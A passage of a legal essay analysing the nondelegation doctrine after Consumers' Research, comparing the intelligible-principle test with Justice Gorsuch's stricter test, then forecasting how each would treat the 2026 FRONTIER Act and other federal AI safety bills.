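Kavanaugh cited this tax and six other early statutes in *Consumers' Research*, and Gorsuch answered most of them in footnotes.

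| Year | What Congress left to the executive | Gorsuch's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | Regulations for paying pensions to wounded soldiers | Not traditionally legislative |
| 1790 | Patents for inventions that officials thought useful and important | Not traditionally legislative |
| 1790 | Rules for licensed trade with Indian tribes | None specifically |
| 1792 | The Postmaster General's choice among post roads and ways of carrying mail | Not traditionally legislative |
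| 1794 | Embargoes on shipping | Historically an executive power, and limited to a recess of Congress |
| 1796 | The manner in which federal officers helped enforce quarantines | None specifically |
| 1798 | Changes to property-tax assessments | Congress had capped the tax at $2 million and divided it among the states |

His answer on post roads is awkward for his own side. The Constitution lists post roads and patents among the powers of Congress, and the 1791 debate helps Wurman only if members were right to regard the choice of routes as legislative. The rules for Indian trade are also difficult, because they governed private traders and Congress gave the President no standard for writing them. Gorsuch might treat them as foreign affairs, since the United States dealt with the tribes by treaty.

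Wurman's evidence makes it hard to say that the founders recognized no limit on delegation. But Gorsuch also needs evidence that they drew the line between policy and detail. The record from the 1790s is thin on this, partly because, as Kavanaugh conceded, the early federal government regulated much less private conduct.

### Whether the challengers wanted a new test

Gorsuch wrote in 2025 that he could leave all this aside because the challengers had said he need not reconsider the test. Consumers' Research did argue for the stricter rule, but its case did not depend on it. It claimed that section 254, the universal-service statute, violated both the original understanding and the modern test, and its lawyers complained that the phrase "intelligible principle" had produced more confusion than clarity. But they also told the justices that the Court could decide the case "simply by applying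 its existing tests as written".

Some of the challengers' allies wanted the Court to go further than the challengers had asked. In a friend-of-the-court brief, the Cato Institute (2025) asked the Court to "clarify or replace" the test. The essay in *Regulation* later faulted others on the challengers' side for not attacking the test as wholly inadequate.

The six justices in the majority held that the FCC's charge passed the existing test. They did not have to decide whether Gorsuch's test would be better, which limits what one can infer from the result.

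### A tax without a rate

Gorsuch and the majority agreed that Congress must give more guidance when it hands over more power. He regarded the carriers' contributions as a tax, and taxation as one of a government's greatest powers. Looking at past delegations of that power, he found no case in which the Supreme Court had let an agency levy a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate. The first federal income tax, in 1861, took 3 percent of income above $800, and Congress still sets the rates today. His only exceptions were property taxes like the one of 1798, where Congress had set the total to be raised.

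Section 254 sets neither a rate nor a total for carriers' contributions. Gorsuch noted that carriers paid less than 4 percent of the relevant revenue in 1998 and nearly 37 percent in 2025, although Congress had not changed the statute.

Kagan replied that Gorsuch had invented a special rule for taxes, which the Court had refused to do in *J.W. Hampton* and again in *Skinner*. Gorsuch pointed out that both of those statutes set numerical limits. The tariff could move only 50 percent from four cents, and the pipeline charges in *Skinner* could not exceed 105 percent of what Congress had appropriated. Kagan answered that the Court had not relied on those limits in either case. Her argument is stronger because, although both statutes would satisfy Gorsuch's rule, the reasoning in the two opinions gives it little support.

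Gorsuch's explanation of why many agencies may collect fees without a cap was stronger. A fee repays a benefit to the payer or a cost the payer imposes, so that benefit or cost limits the charge. A bank's deposit-insurance premium, for example, depends on its risk of failing. Carriers, by contrast, pay for other people's phone service, and the amount depends on how much service the FCC decides to support. Kagan replied that the contributions also cover a cost, since they pay for running a program Congress had ordered.

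The jump to 37 percent overstates the growth in the Fund's spending. Spending rose from $2.29 billion in 1998 to $8.59 billion in 2024, a little less than fourfold before adjusting for inflation, while the rate rose more than ninefold. The revenue subject to the charge must therefore have shrunk by more than half, and Gorsuch acknowledged that this explained part of the increase.

Spending is the better measure, but the two justices disagreed about which year to measure it from. Adjusted for inflation, it nearly doubled from 1998. Kagan started from 1999 because some programs had barely begun in 1998. The rural health care program, for example, did not accept applications until May of that year. Her starting point gives a much smaller rise. Gorsuch replied that growth since the early days was exactly what a cap would have controlled, and that the FCC had already had two years to prepare.

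Gorsuch also addressed the hypothetical cap of $5 trillion, which Kagan thought would limit nothing. He argued that members of Congress would have to explain to voters why they had supported a possible $5 trillion tax on phone service. He expected that few would, so Congress would have to choose a realistic number. This is a good argument for making Congress vote on a figure, but it does not show that the figure would guide the agency, which is what the intelligible-principle test requires.

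### What it means to "consider" a factor

Gorsuch also rejected Kagan's reading of the criteria for supporting a service, such as whether most households already buy it. The statute tells the FCC only to "consider" them. He cited appeals-court decisions holding that an agency told to consider a factor must reach a conclusion about it but may give it little weight. He accused the majority of rewriting the law to save it.

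Kagan answered that the criteria are part of the definition of universal service, so the FCC cannot trade one off against another. The government's lawyer had agreed with her, but Gorsuch gave that little weight because the FCC had taken the opposite view for decades.

Gorsuch's reading seems more natural given the ordinary meaning of "consider". He also thought the majority's reading would cause trouble without achieving much. Under that reading, a program begun in 2017 might now be unlawful because it pays for broadband speeds that most households had not yet bought. Yet the FCC could apparently buy everyone a cell phone and a plan, because most people already have them. Kagan's reading offers some protection against that, since the money must go to the groups Congress named and the charge must not make other services unaffordable.

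### Footnote 9

In footnote 9, the majority did not rule on the two provisions on "additional" and "advanced" services, which Consumers' Research had not specifically challenged. These provisions cover schools, libraries and health care providers, and the criteria that Kagan read as mandatory do not apply to them.

Gorsuch overstated the point when he called this the first time in a long while that the Court had "confronted a statutory delegation and found no way to save it", because the majority did not try to save it. But he was right that the provisions are more open to challenge. In 2024 the FCC used them to fund Wi-Fi hotspots that students and library patrons could take home, and he saw little to stop the agency from supplying one to anyone with a library card. The FCC reversed the hotspot decision in September 2025.

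The challengers first asked the Fifth Circuit for more briefing in the original case. The FCC opposed the request in its *Respondents' Opposition to Petitioners' Motion for Supplemental Briefing*, relying on the Supreme Court's conclusion that there had been "no impermissible transfer of authority".

A second case challenges the charge for the last quarter of 2025 and raises the issue directly. Consumers' Research's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026), filed in April, argues that the two provisions set no meaningful limit on what the FCC can raise and spend. According to the challengers, the FCC concedes that the main criteria do not apply and relies on restrictions within the provisions, beginning with the list of eligible recipients. If the judges agree with the FCC, the challengers want them to state the restrictions precisely. The challengers also argue that the FCC never showed that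 its charge complies with the mandatory criteria announced in 2025. Kagan's narrow reading has thus given them a statutory argument they can win without any change in constitutional law.

Elsewhere, the lower courts have given challengers little encouragement. Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit wrote in 2023 that the doctrine had become a "punchline", but he reluctantly voted to uphold the telephone charge because he considered himself bound by precedent. The Fifth Circuit ruled against the charge in July 2024, then rejected several other nondelegation challenges. Consumers' Research cited those rejections to reassure the justices that a ruling in its favor would not endanger many other statutes.

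### Where the justices stand

By the end of 2019, Gorsuch seemed close to a five-justice majority. Roberts and Thomas had joined his dissent, Alito was willing to reconsider the test, and Kavanaugh wrote in *Paul v. United States* that November that Gorsuch's analysis might "warrant further consideration in future cases". Kavanaugh was mainly interested in major policy questions, which he thought Congress might have to decide itself.

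The evidence since then points the other way. In 2024 the Court declined to hear *Allstates Refractory Contractors v. Su*, a challenge to the government's power to set "reasonably necessary or appropriate" workplace safety standards. Accepting a case takes four votes, and only Thomas and Gorsuch recorded that they would have heard this one. In *Consumers' Research* in 2025, Thomas and Alito joined Gorsuch's dissent, while Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett, who had replaced a member of the *Gundy* plurality, joined Kagan's majority opinion.

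Kavanaugh's change is more significant because he explained it, writing that the existing test may have lasted because nobody could agree on a workable and principled alternative. Roberts wrote nothing in either case. He may have given up on the stricter test, or he may have thought that section 254 contained enough policy to pass the test the parties argued about. Based on the 2025 votes, Gorsuch needs two more justices for a majority.

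Gorsuch may not have Thomas's vote in every case either. In *Learning Resources*, the February 2026 tariff case, Thomas wrote a separate dissent arguing that the doctrine covers only the core of legislative power, which he defined as setting the rules for when the government may take someone's life, liberty or property. He regarded importing goods as a privilege, so Congress could let the President set the duties on them. Gorsuch objected that this would allow Congress to give away most of the powers the Constitution lists. Thomas could therefore uphold a broad delegation over foreign trade that Gorsuch would strike down, but both would apply the doctrine to a rule that exposed people to fines or prison for their conduct within the United States.

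## Where the two tests divide on a frontier AI statute

The intelligible-principle test would probably allow every major power in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 on the most capable AI models. Justice Gorsuch's stricter test would mainly threaten one of them, the power to set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. The bill lists the subjects those requirements must address but does not indicate how strict they should be.

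These are forecasts inferred from the cases. Scholars have written at length about delegation in general, but nobody appears to have published an analysis of this bill under either test. The closest legal commentary concerns the executive branch acting on its own. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) discusses an unpublished White House framework for approving models, and it is unclear even which models the framework covers.

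### The bill and its revision

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), his cosponsors were Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members from each party. The House referred the bill to two committees. It will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

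Trahan has since revised the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). On November 19 she released a summary of the new version, with the full text to follow, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Two weeks later, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not joined the new version, that it would leave stronger state laws in place, and that it contained no binding federal safety standards. Trahan's changes could alter the forecasts, which depend heavily on single words in the July text.

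The July bill would divide the powers it grants between the Secretary of Commerce and a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint. Neither would run an independent agency, so Justice Kavanaugh's reservation about officials beyond the President's control would not apply.

### Which developers the Act would cover

The sponsors wrote the thresholds into the bill. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its developer counts as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending counts as very large and has further duties.

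The Under Secretary could raise these figures but not lower them. The new figures would have to "encompass the artificial intelligence models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest. In setting them, the Under Secretary would have to take account of training costs, inflation and efficiency gains.

*J.W. Hampton* is the closest precedent, because Congress also set a number there and let an official adjust it for a stated purpose. But President Coolidge could raise or lower a duty by at most 50 percent, while the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold tenfold or more. Justice Kagan would probably accept that wider range because the criterion would stay fixed even as the number changed, as with the "evolving" level of telephone service in *Consumers' Research*.

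Gorsuch could accept the power as fact-finding. He would also have less reason to worry about liberty, because the official could only release developers from the Act. Any penalty would rest on numbers Congress had chosen.

But a power only to raise the thresholds fits its own criterion badly. If more efficient training methods made a smaller model dangerous, the threshold should fall under that criterion, but the Under Secretary could not lower it. Congress could fix this by letting the Under Secretary move the thresholds in either direction. The Under Secretary could then decide who was exposed to penalties, which is what troubled Gorsuch about the Attorney General's power over sex offenders convicted before the registration law.

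Large developers would also pay registration fees "sufficient to offset the expenses" of registering them. Kagan has read "sufficient" as limiting how much can be charged, and Gorsuch accepts fees without a cap when they cover costs the payer creates. This delegation should therefore survive either test.

### How strict the minimum requirements could be

Each large developer would have to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The sponsors listed nine things the plan must explain, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft, responds to incidents and decides whether to release a model.

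The Under Secretary would have to issue "regulations establishing minimum requirements" for these plans within 180 days and review the rules every year. The rules must cover all nine subjects "at a minimum", so they could apparently cover others.

Suppose the Under Secretary wrote rules on risk thresholds, the points at which a developer treats a capability as dangerous. One rule might make each developer state what chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack it would tolerate. Another might forbid any developer to tolerate a chance above one in 10,000. Either could count as a minimum requirement for the plan, but only the second would have an official pick the number for the industry instead of leaving it to each developer.

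The nearest precedent is the power to set workplace safety standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate", which the Supreme Court declined to review in 2024. Kagan would look for a policy and boundaries. The AI statute has a defined danger, nine subjects and a limited class of developers, which is much more guidance than "public interest" gave the old radio regulators. It lacks a word like "requisite", which in *Whitman* tied the strictness of the air standards to their purpose. Adding one would make the delegation safer, and the sponsors would give up almost nothing.

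Gorsuch would probably allow the rule that makes developers state a number. But choosing the number means deciding how much danger the public should accept, and he would leave that to Congress, particularly when violations of the framework section could cost $1 million a day.

A court could avoid the problem by reading the power narrowly, which has some support in the text. The plan must contain "information relating to how" the developer does each task, and the thresholds are those "utilized by such developer". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill also calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". This is better support than Justice Stevens had for his reading in the benzene case. But the narrow reading, though safest in court, protects the public least, because a developer could comply with a carefully documented plan built around a reckless threshold.

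The penalties raise a separate drafting problem. They apply to violations of section 4, which lists the nine subjects but doesn't mention the rules the Under Secretary issues under section 3. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the plans must conform to those rules, but a developer facing a fine would point out that section 4 itself doesn't require this.

### Suspending a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

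The sponsors defined the harm closely. There must be "a foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
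- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, for at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days. A model could therefore stay suspended for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. The Secretary could then renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal would require a new finding on current facts. If the risk had passed, the Secretary would have to lift the order.

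This power is much closer to the embargo law of 1794, under which the President also had to find a danger and the measure expired, than to the hot-oil power in *Panama Refining*, which required no finding. It looks secure under the existing test.

Gorsuch might accept this power as fact-finding, as in the 1907 bridge case. Whether a model has given someone a recipe for a nerve agent is a question of fact. It is harder to classify the judgment that a one-in-1,000 chance of 60 deaths is "material", and the bill doesn't say how likely the harm must be. The Secretary "may" act after making the finding but doesn't have to, so an official could let a dangerous model continue because it was useful. I suspect this power would survive the stricter test in an obvious emergency but could fail if a Secretary used it against a remote risk.

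The definition of "imminent" makes that more likely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which doesn't require the harm itself to be near. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could suspend a model today because it might help someone build a weapon in five years. A court could require the harm to be near, since that is what "imminent" ordinarily means, but the sponsors would do better to write that requirement into the definition.

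The time limits make the Secretary reconsider and give judges regular occasions to review the reasons, but they do not help anyone decide whether a risk is serious enough. The Secretary also could not cure a defect in the delegation by publishing strict methods for assessing models, because under *Whitman* an agency's self-restraint has no bearing on whether a statute delegates too much power.

The constitutional question could reach court early. Courts ordinarily could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, but the House bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 is unconstitutional. A developer that wanted judicial review in the first 45 days would therefore have a strong reason to plead nondelegation, even if it expected to lose.

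### Private verifiers

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess their safety measures. That requirement raises an issue under the private nondelegation doctrine.

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Under a 1935 statute, coal companies that produced more than two-thirds of the country's tonnage could agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, and the agreement bound the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power over a business to competitors whose interests might conflict with its own. The Court also held that the scheme violated the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause.

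Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the arrangement because the commission, not the industry, set the prices.

*Consumers' Research* followed the 1940 case. A private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, runs the telephone fund day to day and projects the fund's costs each quarter. Kagan found that the FCC was in control. The FCC chooses the company's board and approves its budget, FCC rules forbid the company to make policy, and anyone who objects to its decisions can appeal to the FCC. The result was the same even though the FCC's rules treat the projections as approved if the agency does nothing for fourteen days.

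Justice Jackson joined the opinion but doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine exists as a separate rule. She saw no basis for it in the Constitution's text and suggested that the Court examine the question in a later case. If she is right, a developer might still argue that a biased verifier had denied it due process, but could not object merely because the verifier was private.

Under the July bill, a verifier's finding would mostly not be binding until an official acted on it. After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or would do in response. The verifier would give its opinion of that response within a week, and the developer would have to include the opinion in a report to the Under Secretary. No provision expressly requires the developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations, although one sentence refers to "corrective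 action obligations". If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary "for consideration of an emergency order", and the Secretary would decide whether to issue one.

The verifier's requests for information would have more force. A developer that refused access to records or staff "reasonably necessary" for the assessment could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general would have to sue, and a judge could decide whether the request was reasonable.

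*Carter Coal* is also a poor match because applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, so a developer would not be answering to its rivals. The likelier danger is leniency, since developers would choose and hire their own verifiers.

The better objection is to the standard the verifiers would apply, which is whether a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Justice Rehnquist complained in the benzene case that Congress had not decided whether to weigh lives against costs. These sponsors did decide to weigh benefits against risk, but they gave no common measure for comparing, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of an epidemic. A verifier would be making something much closer to a policy judgment than the telephone company does when it estimates costs under FCC rules.

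The Under Secretary would supervise that judgment by approving each verifier's methods in advance, and could grant a licence only after finding "every element" of the applicant's plan adequate. Kagan would probably accept this. Gorsuch could object that the Under Secretary, by approving the methods, would be choosing the acceptable level of danger and therefore making policy, even if the verifier was not.

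The Under Secretary could also create a new problem through the licensing rules, which must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". If a rule made every recommendation compulsory as soon as a verifier issued it, the scheme would begin to resemble the coal statute of 1935. Letting developers appeal to the Under Secretary before a recommendation became binding would make the scheme more like the one in *Sunshine Anthracite*.

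### A licence on any terms

To see where the two tests differ, suppose Congress enacted a one-sentence statute: "The Secretary may license frontier models on such terms as he sees fit."

The major questions doctrine would not stop the Secretary from licensing models, because Congress would have clearly authorized it. But the Secretary could license every model or none, and could charge a dollar for a license or demand the source code, without breaking the law. The statute should fail both tests because, like the hot-oil provision, it would give a court nothing to check the Secretary's decisions against.

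If Congress replaced "on such terms as he sees fit" with "on terms necessary to prevent catastrophic risk", and defined catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act does, Kagan would find a policy and a boundary and would probably uphold the statute. Gorsuch would still see an official deciding which risks to tolerate and what every developer must do about them. A large share of realistic AI legislation would divide the two tests in the same way.

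### The other proposals of 2026

Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing example. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Before reaching nondelegation, a court would have to ask whether any statute authorizes the administration's framework. Schiff's bill would provide that authority, and courts would then look at the criteria for approval.

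The SAFE AI Act would go further on substance. Its sponsors, Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, first published an outline. The announcement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promised "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A discussion draft followed within two weeks. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

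Deciding how fast AI should advance is a far larger power than deciding what a safety plan should contain. Even under the existing test, Congress must give more guidance as the power it delegates grows, so this provision would need a firm criterion for when to impose a limit and how strict to make it. Under the stricter test, Congress would probably have to set the limit itself.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. They had published no text by mid-September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized Reuters' reporting on the talks. A company could challenge a decision in federal court, but the judge would still need a standard for what counts as "unsafe".

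Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would have the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the targets as systems deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Capability alone would be a broad condition for a shutdown, since a model may be capable of great harm for years without anyone using it to cause harm. Most of the limit on the department's power would have to come from the emergency condition.

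### Whether national security would loosen the test

Kavanaugh thinks the nondelegation doctrine has less force in national security, and these bills concern weapons and cyberattacks. He would probably give the Secretary more discretion to suspend a model that a foreign government was using to attack a power grid.

That would be harder to extend to the rest of the bill. The sponsors drafted the FRONTIER Act as a regulation of interstate and foreign commerce, and most of its duties concern what American companies write, publish and test at home. Gorsuch asks whether the President shares constitutional authority over the subject, and a dangerous purpose abroad would not by itself give the President shared authority over those companies. In the 2026 tariff case, Roberts and Barrett also declined to make a foreign-affairs exception to the major questions doctrine for tariffs.

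Moving the power to Homeland Security would not change this analysis much, because the order would still restrict what a private company could do with its own software. Thomas might well vote to strike down the power, because he thinks Congress must write the rules that put a person's liberty at stake, and anyone who willfully violated an emergency order under section 8 could go to prison for up to ten years.
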